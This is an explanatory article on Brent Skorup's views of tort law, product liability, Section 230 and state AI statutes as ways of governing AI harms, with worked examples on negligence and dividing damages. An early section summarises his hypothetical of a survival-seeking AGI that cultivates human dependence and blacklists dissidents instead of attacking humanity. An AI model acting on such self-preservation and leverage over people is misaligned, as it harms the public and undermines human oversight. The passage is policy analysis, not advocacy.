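# Brent Skorup on tort law and common-law liability for AI

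## Skorup's work on AI and the law of torts

Brent Skorup is a technology and constitutional lawyer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. In the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI), his work points toward the view that courts applying existing tort law case by case will handle the harm AI does better than legislators who write detailed rules in advance. Tort law lets a person harmed by another's wrong sue for compensation. Most American tort law is common law, which judges make through decisions in individual cases, each building on earlier ones.

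According to the Cato Institute's biography, Skorup has an economics degree from Wheaton College and a law degree from George Mason University, and he clerked at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, and for a committee of the House of Representatives. He was later a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason, where his profile lists his fields as transportation technology, telecommunications, aviation and wireless policy. He scored the states on their readiness for drone commerce, argued for markets in airspace and sat on a Texas task force on autonomous vehicles. He is now a legal fellow in Cato's Robert A. Levy Center for Constitutional Studies. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists his current areas as free speech, technology law, Fourth Amendment protections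 (the constitutional limits on government searches), regulation and property law, but, like the Mercatus profile, does not list torts.

### His writings on AI

Most of Skorup's writing on AI concerns surveillance, economic growth and state power. The connection with tort law comes mainly from a law review article on Section 230 (the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others) and a 2019 comment on autonomous vehicles. Applying their reasoning to AI in general is an inference, though a natural one.

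Skorup sets out his views on AI risk in *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay for the Mercatus Center's magazine *Discourse*. He grants that AI may pose "large mortal risks" and compares it with the motor vehicle, which Americans keep using despite more than 350,000 road deaths in a decade. He rejects the scenario in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason and plan much as a person can, sets out to exterminate humanity. He argues that an AGI clever enough to want to survive would know that it needs people to pay the server bills, replace the cooling fans and mend the cables that squirrels chew through. It would also expect sabotage and guerrilla war if it attacked, so it would do better to cultivate human partners and reward them. Skorup therefore expects "domestication", a slide into dependence in which most people live comfortably while felons,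 dissidents and disruptive drunks end up on no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists.

The weak point of this argument is the premise that an AGI would need humans to maintain it. Skorup himself expects robots to take over work in kitchens and warehouses, and an AGI with capable robots would need people much less. The argument also depends on the AGI calculating well, and it does not rule out a catastrophe caused by a machine's mistake or a person's malice.

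AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Skorup uses the word more loosely, for the fit between a technology and the well-being of the people who live with it. His example of a bad fit is the high-speed road that brought jobs and trade but destroyed the neighborhoods in its path. He argues that a pause in AI development would worsen the fit because it would restrict commercial services while armies and intelligence agencies carried on. For example, he notes that the US military has flown drones of more than three tons for twenty years, whereas in 2023 the rules required Walmart to have two licensed operators for each delivery and limited its Florida flights to one mile. This criticism of rules written in advance is the closest the essay comes to the argument for courts, but Skorup does not propose lawsuits instead of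 such rules.

He is less wary of advance rules when the government uses AI. In *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties* (2023), a Mercatus Center policy brief for state officials that does not discuss liability for accidents, he recommends that states generally require a warrant or court order before agencies acquire privately held video. He also opposes city mandates that make bars and convenience stores install cameras and open the recordings to police, citing *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held that forcing owners to accept cable TV wires and boxes on their property was an unconstitutional taking. He reasons from cable boxes to cameras by analogy, as common lawyers do, although the law here is constitutional. He wants attorneys general or other officials who answer to voters to approve government use of commercially available personal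 data, and he asks advisory bodies to guard against abuse when banks use AI to decide whose accounts to close and tax agencies use it to choose whom to audit.

Skorup and Anastasia Boden, a constitutional lawyer, wrote "Welcoming Our AI Overlords and Improving Americans' Access to Justice" for *The Future of Law in an AI World*, a 2024 Federalist Society symposium in Washington. The paper is about how AI could make legal services accessible to people who now go without them, and which regulations hinder this. It is indirectly relevant to tort law because a legal system that relies on injured people to sue depends on their finding a lawyer.

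Skorup's shorter work from his Mercatus years includes "AI Alignment and Future Threats" and "The Emerging Global Divide Over AI Regulation", which, judging by their titles, address AI safety and national regulation. It also includes radio interviews on AI regulation and a podcast on copyright in AI training. His talks to Federalist Society student chapters have been about whether AI will bring prosperity or a surveillance state. Cato has also published a colleague's piece on AI liability, Londoño's *Letter to the Editor* (2026), which is not evidence of Skorup's own views.

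### From injury to judgment

Suppose a grocery chain's delivery robot fails to stop at a crossing, knocks a pedestrian down and breaks her hip. She does not need a statute on delivery robots to have a claim. Tort law governs a vast range of risky activities by default, as explained in an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a guide from a directory of attorneys, notes that some states have passed laws on particular aspects of AI but that there is no comprehensive regime for AI liability claims, so these claims fall under tort law for now.

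The pedestrian's lawyer, who in injury cases usually works for a share of any award, files a complaint against the grocery chain, the robot's manufacturer or both. The defendants may ask the judge to dismiss it, and the judge then decides whether the facts she alleges would, if true, entitle her to anything. If the case survives, the two sides enter discovery, in which each must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The documents here include sensor logs, test results and any emails about earlier near misses, and experts are needed to interpret them. Discovery is often the expensive part of a suit. At trial the pedestrian has to persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not. If she succeeds, the court enters judgment for damages to cover her medical bills, lost wages and pain. The loser may appeal, and the appellate court's written opinion then guides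 judges in later robot cases. Most suits settle long before an appeal, though, and a settlement sets no precedent.

### Negligence

Her most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She must prove duty, breach, causation and injury.

Duty is seldom in doubt when a company sends heavy machines out among people. Manufacturers owe it even to victims they never dealt with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a motorist sue the maker of a car whose wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts in other states adopted the same rule over the following decades.

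Breach is where most of the fighting happens. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Applied carefully, the negligence test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. In an invented example, a robot without a second sensor has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a $100,000 injury, an expected loss of $200. The sensor would cut the chance to 0.05 percent, an expected loss of $50, and so save $150 a year. Leaving it off is negligent if it costs $60 a year but not if it costs $400. Juries rarely see such arithmetic. Judges tell them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, and expert witnesses present any calculations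 that have been made.

Causation has two parts. The pedestrian must show that she would have escaped injury but for the breach. If she stepped out from behind a van too late for any sensor to help, the missing sensor did not cause her injury. The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct careless, so a thief who trips over the parked robot while running from the police has a weak claim based on its sensors.

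A broken hip easily satisfies the last element. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial or emotional harm, and a chatbot can cause plenty of both. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Judges would do this step by step, much as they did with the duty of manufacturers.

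### Product defects and strict liability

The pedestrian can also sue the manufacturer under product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defects in manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a loose brake connector on this one robot when it left the factory. A design defect is a fault in the plans themselves, such as cameras that fail in low sun on every robot of the model. A warning defect would be the lack of any instruction in the grocery chain's manual to keep the robots indoors in heavy rain.

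The manufacturer is strictly liable for the loose connector, which means it pays for the harm caused no matter how careful its quality control was. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the 1960s and at first described all defects in the same terms. But a court cannot judge a design by comparing it with the maker's plans, because the design is the plan, so it needs another standard. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners whose summaries of the common law carry great weight in court, adopted one in 1998. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. To apply this test, a court weighs the cost of the second sensor against the injuries it would prevent, which is Hand's comparison applied to the robot rather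 than to the company's conduct. Some states ask, instead or in addition, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but in much of the country a plaintiff who claims a design defect has to prove something close to negligence. The law on inadequate warnings has also moved toward negligence.

If a nearly new robot veers off the sidewalk for no apparent reason, the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, so the pedestrian need not find the faulty part. Accidents of that sort must ordinarily come from defects, and the evidence must exclude other likely causes. Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring a similar doctrine into negligence for foundation models. The idea is appealing because even the engineers who built such a model often cannot trace a particular output to a particular mistake.

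Outside product cases, courts reserve strict liability for a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully they are done, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Sidewalk robots would almost certainly not qualify today. If they did, the pedestrian would have to show only that the robot caused her injury, and the price of the sensor would not matter. In the invented figures, each robot still causes $50 a year in expected injuries after the grocery chain fits the sensor. Strict liability would shift that $50 from the pedestrians, who bear it under negligence, to the chain. Some AI safety advocates want strict liability for advanced AI, and Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes in the law to make AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

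### Liability after harm and rules before it

All of these claims begin with an injury. With a prescriptive statute, lawmakers tell companies in advance what they must do, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A legislature might cap sidewalk robots at four miles an hour and require a remote operator for each. An inspector could then fine a company whose robot went six miles an hour on an empty street. The drone rules Skorup complains about work this way, although regulators wrote them. Tort law also influences behavior beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for broken hips has a reason to buy the sensor. But under tort law the company decides how to be careful, and finds out only later whether a jury thinks it was careful enough.

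In practice the two overlap. Lawmakers can change tort law by statute, and courts give heavy weight to regulatory rules and industry standards when deciding what care was reasonable, as the Lawfare article points out. In many states a jury may treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, so proof that the robot was speeding would help the pedestrian's case. Compliance usually helps the company less, because it is evidence of care but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

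Writers disagree about how much to rely on courts to govern AI. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is a general defense of leaving new technology to the gradual accumulation of judicial decisions. Ramakrishnan is interested in improving negligence law, but he concludes that tort liability is inadequate for governing the most advanced AI and in some respects "actively perverse", which is a particular worry when society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce those risks before anyone is hurt. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* raises a different doubt. It describes the case for courts as "hard to contest" on the condition that judges resolve disputes expertly and efficiently and that litigants bring suits with merit.

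## Why courts rather than statutes

The argument for courts is that judges rule on evidence of what happened, while legislators writing rules for a new technology have to guess what will go wrong. Other writers have made this argument for AI more directly than Skorup has. His contribution is mostly historical, a long study of how judges treated newspapers, broadcasters and early internet companies.

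### How rules grow out of cases

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. An essay in Big Think, an online magazine, uses their suit to show how the common law applies to a new kind of harm. In the boy's conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot reportedly discouraged him from telling his family about his feelings and gave him information about suicide methods. His parents, like the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot, could sue for a lack of reasonable care without a special statute.

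The court then applies that general standard to one product and one death, using internal documents and expert witnesses. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather knowledge this detailed about a fast-moving technology, so they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules, since they gain much from a favorable rule while each member of the public loses too little to organize against it. A mistaken ruling does less damage at first than a mistaken statute because it binds only the parties and perhaps the lower courts of one state, and judges elsewhere can decline to follow it.

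Later courts extend the ruling or narrow it. Big Think's main example is the railroad. Under most earlier precedent, railroad companies would have had to fence their tracks to keep livestock off. Courts in the Northern states thought the country needed railroads quickly, so they made neighboring landowners build the fences instead. In the mid-twentieth century, judges moved the other way and made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Big Think says this shift contributed to a near-collapse in parts of the liability insurance market, after which the law softened again. The essay counts this adaptability as an advantage over regulation, which it says tends only to accumulate. But it also says that legislatures did some of the softening. And the railroad judges adapted the law by making farmers bear the costs of an industry the judges favored, so adaptability does not guarantee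 that the injured will be treated fairly.

Finally, firms add a safeguard after a competitor loses a suit for lacking it. The standard of care can also rise without anyone amending it. Big Think asks whether a doctor who ignores a diagnostic tool proven to be more accurate than humans still gives patients the care they are owed. A statute that fixed the required accuracy in 2026 would soon be out of date.

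### Duties that apply before any injury

Three states have chosen statutes to regulate the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

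Through reports like these, a state learns within days what a plaintiff might take years to obtain in discovery. These duties mostly concern disclosure and procedure, so Dickinson's complaint that legislators guess at the technology applies less to them than to a law prescribing a model's design. His worry about small firms also applies less here, because New York's revenue threshold exempts small developers. His example is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, after which the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

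Statutes of this kind are more vulnerable than tort law to preemption by Congress. Federal proposals to displace state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" laws, which the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* takes to mean laws that do not single out AI. On that reading, the exemption would cover an ordinary negligence claim but not SB 53, although the institute warns that experts agree on very little about the phrase's exact meaning.

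### Skorup's case against deepfake laws

Skorup most directly attacks AI statutes that regulate speech. In *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, he criticizes state laws on deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate real people or events) in election campaigns. Nearly a third of the states had passed such laws when he wrote. Texas made violations punishable by up to a year in jail. In Minnesota, a repeat offender could go to prison for five years, and resharing a deepfake might count as "disseminating" it. Skorup objects to the laws' vague terms, criminal penalties and lack of exemptions for parody and satire. He accepts that laws requiring only clear and simple disclosures may survive in court.

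Skorup's sharpest criticism is of California's AB 2839, signed in September 2024. It let any recipient of materially deceptive election content sue whoever distributed it, and the winner could collect attorney's fees. Skorup calls this a "bounty hunter" provision and predicts a frenzy of litigation. His objection to these lawsuits is consistent with a preference for tort law, because a tort plaintiff must have suffered an injury and a plaintiff under AB 2839 need not have. Skorup does not draw that comparison himself.

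The courts largely agreed with him. A federal judge blocked nearly all of the law within weeks. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, explains that the later ruling striking down the law accepted the state's interest in honest elections but faulted the law for reaching beyond cases of actual harm. The University of Baltimore Law Review's *Before the Truth Puts on Its Shoes* (2025) recounts that the same judge threw out a companion law because it conflicted with Section 230, the subject of Skorup's longest work on liability.

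### From the wire services to Section 230

In *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law* (2020), Skorup and Jennifer Huddleston, then his colleague at Mercatus, respond to critics who call Section 230 a radical break with the common law. They argue that judges had been cutting back publishers' liability for sixty years, and that Congress only hastened the result. Their evidence comes mainly from defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement.

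Under the old rule, anyone who repeated a defamatory statement was as liable as its author, even without knowing that it was defamatory. In 1889 a Massachusetts court applied this rule to a railroad that had posted a defamatory notice on its bulletin board. Telegraph news services made the rule burdensome for newspapers. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), Florida's Supreme Court held that a newspaper that reprinted a defamatory dispatch from a news service was liable only if it had been careless or reckless in reproducing it. The court reasoned that no newspaper could verify every dispatch and still print the news on time. Later courts called this the wire service defense.

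The problem arose again with radio, when the host of a sponsored NBC program ad-libbed that an establishment was "a rotten hotel" and the hotel sued the network. In *Summit Hotel v. NBC* (1939), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed the judgment against NBC. It held that a broadcaster that leases out airtime is not liable for an impromptu remark if it took care in choosing the lessee. The judges wanted a rule that would protect the public without overburdening the industry.

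Over the following decades the defense spread to publishers and broadcasters that did more than reprint a dispatch. In 1987 a federal court let Newsweek use it for an original story that relied on earlier news reports. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1992), a class of 4,700 apple growers sued three local stations for carrying a national program about chemicals used on apples. The stations could cut programs and occasionally did. The judge still refused to hold them liable, because liability would have required every local station to have a full-time editorial board with access to experts. By then courts spoke of conduit protection, the rule that someone who merely passes on another's words is not liable for them without fault.

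Two New York courts then had to decide how to classify online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe, which hosted discussion forums, as a distributor and dismissed the claim because the company neither knew nor had reason to know of the defamatory post. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state trial court held Prodigy liable for a user's post because the company moderated its forums and so acted as an editor. The rulings left online companies with two bad options: monitor users' posts constantly, or give up editing and leave everything online. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides.

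This history is good evidence that judges can fit old rules to new technology without instructions from a legislature, but weaker evidence for relying on judges alone. The move from *Layne* to *Cubby* took 58 years, and state legislatures made some of the changes in between. In the early 1950s, broadcasters ran a national campaign that led most states to abolish strict liability for defamation on the air. Dickinson warns about this kind of industry influence on legislation, and here it moved the law in the direction that Skorup and Huddleston welcome.

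The First Amendment also led courts to limit liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not hold booksellers strictly liable for obscene books, because they would then stock only what they had inspected. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it required public officials suing for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. No comparable principle protects the maker of a delivery robot that breaks someone's hip, so courts might not limit liability in the same way when AI causes physical injuries. In the cases that Skorup and Huddleston trace, courts adapted the law by reducing liability. That suits people who fear that lawsuits will stifle a young industry, but it should worry anyone who expects the courts to restrain AI companies.

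In the working paper that preceded the article, Skorup and Huddleston (2019) argue that judges would probably have arrived at something like Section 230 on their own, "albeit more gradually". Their best evidence is *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), in which New York's highest court treated Prodigy as a conduit under the common law even though it reserved the right to screen messages. They also cite a 2010 study by the law professor David Ardia, who found that most Section 230 cases would have come out the same way under the common law. But the New York court ruled three years after Congress enacted Section 230, and Ardia also wrote that the statute halted judges' attempts to adapt the common law. The statute may also have gone further than the courts would have. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it to a company that the victim had asked to remove the posts, whereas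 CompuServe had won under the common law partly because it did not know what was on its forum. Skorup and Huddleston reply that courts very rarely held conduits liable, even when the conduits knew what they were carrying.

Skorup and Huddleston acknowledge that waiting for the courts would have had drawbacks. Online services could not tell in advance where their users were, so any provider with users in New York would have had to fear *Stratton Oakmont*. In the meantime, Skorup and Huddleston expect that companies would have removed lawful posts to be safe, which they call "fear-based overcompliance". Lawsuits are also expensive even for the winner. The two cite a 2019 report by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, which put the cost of a motion to dismiss at $15,000 to $80,000 and the cost of defending a case through discovery at $100,000 to more than $500,000.

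In his most detailed study of the common law, Skorup credits a statute, Section 230, with rescuing an industry from a bad ruling. Section 230 limits liability and leaves companies to set their own rules for moderating posts, rather than prescribing rules for them. Skorup and Huddleston would accept a few exceptions that make a service liable if it fails to remove material after receiving notice. They set three conditions: people broadly agree that the material has minimal value as speech, simple software or non-experts can recognize it, and removing it takes down little legitimate speech. Child abuse images meet all three, and they think sexual images shared without the subject's consent may too. They cite copyright as a warning, since 13.3 percent of takedown requests in one sample under the 1998 copyright statute concerned infringing material that could not be found. The three conditions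 amount to a test for when legislators know enough to act, and Dickinson's broader case for restraint has no test as concrete.

### The 2019 comment on autonomous vehicles

Skorup and Huddleston turned to physical safety when General Motors asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to exempt automated vehicles from some of its standards. They supported exemptions in a public comment, which they also submitted to a House subcommittee as *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Huddleston and Skorup 2019). For a technology that is still developing, they favor "soft law", meaning guidance documents, working groups and other informal tools, over formal rules. They call soft law a second-best solution that gives legislators and agencies time to learn, and they think NHTSA should grant exemptions case by case in the meantime.

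Their legal argument rests on the word "unreasonably." The statute allows exemptions for low-emission vehicles if the exemption would not "unreasonably lower the safety level" of the vehicle. Other grounds for exemption generally require the applicant to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as the standard demands. Skorup and Huddleston conclude that a low-emission vehicle may fall somewhat short of the standard, provided the loss of safety is not excessive. They rely on the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, who observed that a ban on what is unreasonable permits everything else. Negligence law also uses a reasonableness standard, but here a regulator applies it before the cars reach the road, and no injured person takes part.

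To show the harm delay could do, they use a model by two Mercatus colleagues, Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney, who estimated in 2016 that a 10 percent delay in deployment would mean about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years. They also cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which estimated that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles could lead to as many as half a million deaths over the long term. These figures depend on automated vehicles being much safer than human drivers and on how quickly people adopt them. The figures are an argument against delay from any source, including lawsuits, because a manufacturer that fears a ruinous verdict may hold back a car just as it would for a regulator.

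Skorup and Huddleston also concede that if NHTSA keeps deciding case by case and never writes more general rules, uncertainty about what it will allow could slow development. They therefore regard exemptions as a stopgap until it updates its standards. In 2025 the Department of Transportation extended an exemption for testing and demonstration, previously limited to imports, to American-built vehicles, and it announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver. Federal safety standards can still apply to these vehicles, and their makers can still be liable for defects, as the R Street Institute notes.

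### Delay, cost and conflicting rulings

The objection that courts are too slow has become harder to dismiss as AI lawsuits have accumulated. Wilf-Townsend's *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) looks mainly at copyright, where the central questions were obvious by late 2022. By one count, plaintiffs have since filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from resolved in the trial court. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion while the parties in the Times case argued over output logs and an expert's deposition.

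Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks delay changes how courts rule. Once businesses across the country depend on models trained on copyrighted text, few judges will want to rule that the training was illegal. Even the case that led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement depended on pirated copies, and the judge avoided holding that training itself infringes copyright. If this is right, it weakens the argument for courts, which relies on judges correcting the law as they learn more. By the time they have learned enough, they may feel unable to correct it.

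Part of the reply is that copyright is an extreme case, because a single ruling on training could threaten the whole industry. A suit over one injury seldom threatens so much, and a judge can find one product defective without shutting down the rest. That reply is weaker where the alleged defect is common to every large chatbot. The slowness of courts is also not enough by itself to favor legislation. Big Think concedes that tort cases take years and handle catastrophic risks poorly, but still prefers the common law in the near to medium term because nobody yet knows which of the many feared harms will occur. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks judges could move faster, and he wants policymakers to consider complements to litigation such as clear safe harbors, outside auditors and quicker procedures. With a safe harbor, which protects a company that meets a stated standard, a hospital would know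 how to adopt an AI tool without waiting for another hospital to lose a lawsuit.

R Street objects that the tort system is expensive and produces poor information. It estimates that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the system goes to lawyers and administration instead of the injured. Arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court, and developers may settle weak claims to avoid expense and bad publicity. Judges therefore build the law from an unrepresentative set of cases, which is a serious problem for the claim that courts learn from experience. Private settlements still give the companies involved a reason to avoid paying again, but other companies learn very little from them.

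R Street's proposed remedy is closer to the new state laws than its hostility to regulation would suggest. R Street wants transparency that increases with risk, testing for high-stakes uses, and incident reports the whole industry can learn from, though it would rely on voluntary industry standards wherever possible. Courts would then enforce known standards instead of inventing them after an accident. People could still sue, and judges would have better evidence of what a careful company does.

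Conflicting rulings are the remaining problem, and *Stratton Oakmont* shows how much trouble a single trial court can cause. Tort law is mostly state law, so courts in fifty states may reach different answers about the same chatbot. Judges do borrow from one another, and some courts outside New York were treating *Cubby* as persuasive before Congress acted. Statutes also vary, with California allowing 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours. But a developer can meet both deadlines by filing within 72 hours, whereas it cannot look up in advance what a jury in either state will consider reasonable care.

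## Who is liable: developers, deployers and users

Skorup does not appear to have published a rule for dividing responsibility for AI harms among the company that builds a system (the developer), the business that puts it to use (the deployer) and the person who relies on it (the user). His paper with Boden for the Federalist Society symposium is about access to legal services, and his talks to student chapters are about prosperity and surveillance.

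He comes closest in a court filing, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiff-Appellees*. In it, Berry, Skorup and Rutzick (2026) asked a federal appeals court in March 2026 to uphold the ruling against AB 2655, the companion to California's AB 2839. AB 2655 would require large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after a user reports it. The lawyers argue that someone who makes and posts a defamatory image may be liable for it, but the platform hosting it generally is not. California argued that a platform that ignores a report is at fault as a distributor. The lawyers answer that the platform would still have to review the post and decide whether to keep it, which is what a publisher does.

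On this view, the user who made a deepfake is responsible for it. AB 2655 does not regulate the company whose software generated the deepfake, so the dispute leaves that company's liability open. Skorup favors existing doctrine over new statutes, and that doctrine covers developers and deployers in some detail, so it is a reasonable guide to how his approach would treat them.

### The duties of each party

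Suppose a clinic gives its patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. A patient with arthritis takes a drug once a week. The chatbot tells her to take it every day, and the overdose damages her kidneys.

She would sue the developer for a design defect, because a cheap automatic check against approved dosing schedules would have caught the error. If the developer knew from testing that its model confused weekly and daily doses and didn't disclose this, she could also claim failure to warn. A warning can shift responsibility to someone else. Drug makers can meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI tools for professionals. If the developer told the clinic plainly that a pharmacist must review every dosing answer, the clinic's share of the blame grows. But a warning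 does not usually excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safe.

The design claim also assumes that a chatbot is a product. Product liability law developed for physical goods, and a court that regards the chatbot as a service would require the patient to prove negligence. Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that AI needs no liability rules of its own, and that heightened penalties for its use would deter adoption and favor large companies over startups. That criticism applies only weakly to the bill, which mainly extends existing law to software.

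AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that negligence law requires reasonable care from those who deploy a technology, such as the clinic, as well as those who develop it. A careful clinic would choose a system suited to medical questions, set it up as the developer instructs and watch for bad answers. A clinic that had switched off the pharmacist's review to save money would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. It also could not easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

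A stricter rule would treat the chatbot like an employee. An employer is liable for harm its employees carelessly cause within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer was careful, so the clinic would be liable for the dosing answer no matter how well it had chosen the system. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* considers how such a rule might work, using the example of a hired mover who stops for packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car. Courts would have to change the law to adopt this rule, because the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

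The patient may share the blame because she did not check the label on her bottle, which read "once weekly". An unforeseeable misuse can defeat a product claim altogether, but the clinic intended patients to ask the chatbot about medicine.

Users can also harm other people. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them. Yao asks how a court should decide a tort claim over such a brief. If the software presented the invented cases as ones it had retrieved, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labeled them as unverified and the lawyers filed them anyway, the lawyers would bear most of the blame.

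### Dividing the damages

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million and a jury assigns 50 percent of the blame to the developer, 30 percent to the clinic and 20 percent to her. Comparative fault divides damages among the parties by their share of blame, so she can recover $800,000 and bears the other $200,000 herself.

Now suppose the clinic goes bankrupt without insurance and can pay nothing. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $500,000 and the patient loses the clinic's $300,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the full $800,000 from either defendant. The developer therefore pays it all, and its right to recover $300,000 from the clinic is worthless. Some states compromise by dividing the clinic's unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, here five to two.

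| Situation | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Clinic bankrupt, several liability | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Clinic bankrupt, joint and several liability | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Clinic bankrupt, missing share spread | about $714,000 | $0 | about $286,000 |

The choice of rule matters a great deal for AI because a few rich developers supply many small deployers, some of them judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay court-awarded damages. Joint and several liability gives the developer a reason to check that its customers are competent and insured. It also makes the developer pay for a clinic's carelessness, which the developer may have had no practical way to prevent. The companies can shift the cost by contract. For example, the clinic can promise to reimburse the developer for any judgment,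 but that promise does not reduce what the patient can claim, and a bankrupt clinic cannot keep it.

The apportionment rules that a defender of tort law would now apply to AI come partly from statute. Under the older common law, any fault of her own would have barred the patient's entire negligence claim, and that is still the general rule in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia. The high courts of Florida and California replaced that rule in the 1970s, but in most states the legislature did. Legislatures have also cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s.

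### Chatbots as conduits

The developer might try to avoid its share by claiming the conduit protection that courts gave to newspapers and broadcasters. But the intermediaries Skorup and Huddleston describe are companies that provide a platform for content "without actually creating it". The Florida court in *Layne* likewise reasoned that readers see a wire dispatch as a repetition of what its real authors have already published, not as the newspaper's own writing. The chatbot's dosing answer has no earlier author, because the model composed it in reply to the patient's question.

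Skorup and Huddleston explain that courts also placed publishers on a sliding scale, with more liability for those who edited more heavily. A chatbot that writes its own sentences goes a step beyond editing. One that accurately quotes a drug label resembles the newspaper in *Layne*, and one that blends several web pages into a summary falls somewhere between those two.

The practical worry about volume does carry over. No developer can read every answer before the user sees it, just as no newspaper could verify every dispatch. But a newspaper had no control over how the news service gathered its stories, whereas a developer trains and tests the model and can add filters, so it can take care without reading each answer. Skorup and Huddleston's reasons for protecting conduits therefore do not support protecting a developer from claims over its model's own words, though they do not draw this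 inference themselves.

Section 230 leads to a similar result. Under the usual test, as Berry and colleagues describe it, the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information. A chatbot's developer has most difficulty with the last requirement, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* that the computer is plainly creating some original content. Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, took a similar position in a Lawfare podcast debate with Jess Miers of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The best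 argument for coverage is that the user supplies the prompt and other people wrote the training text, although none of them wrote the chatbot's answer.

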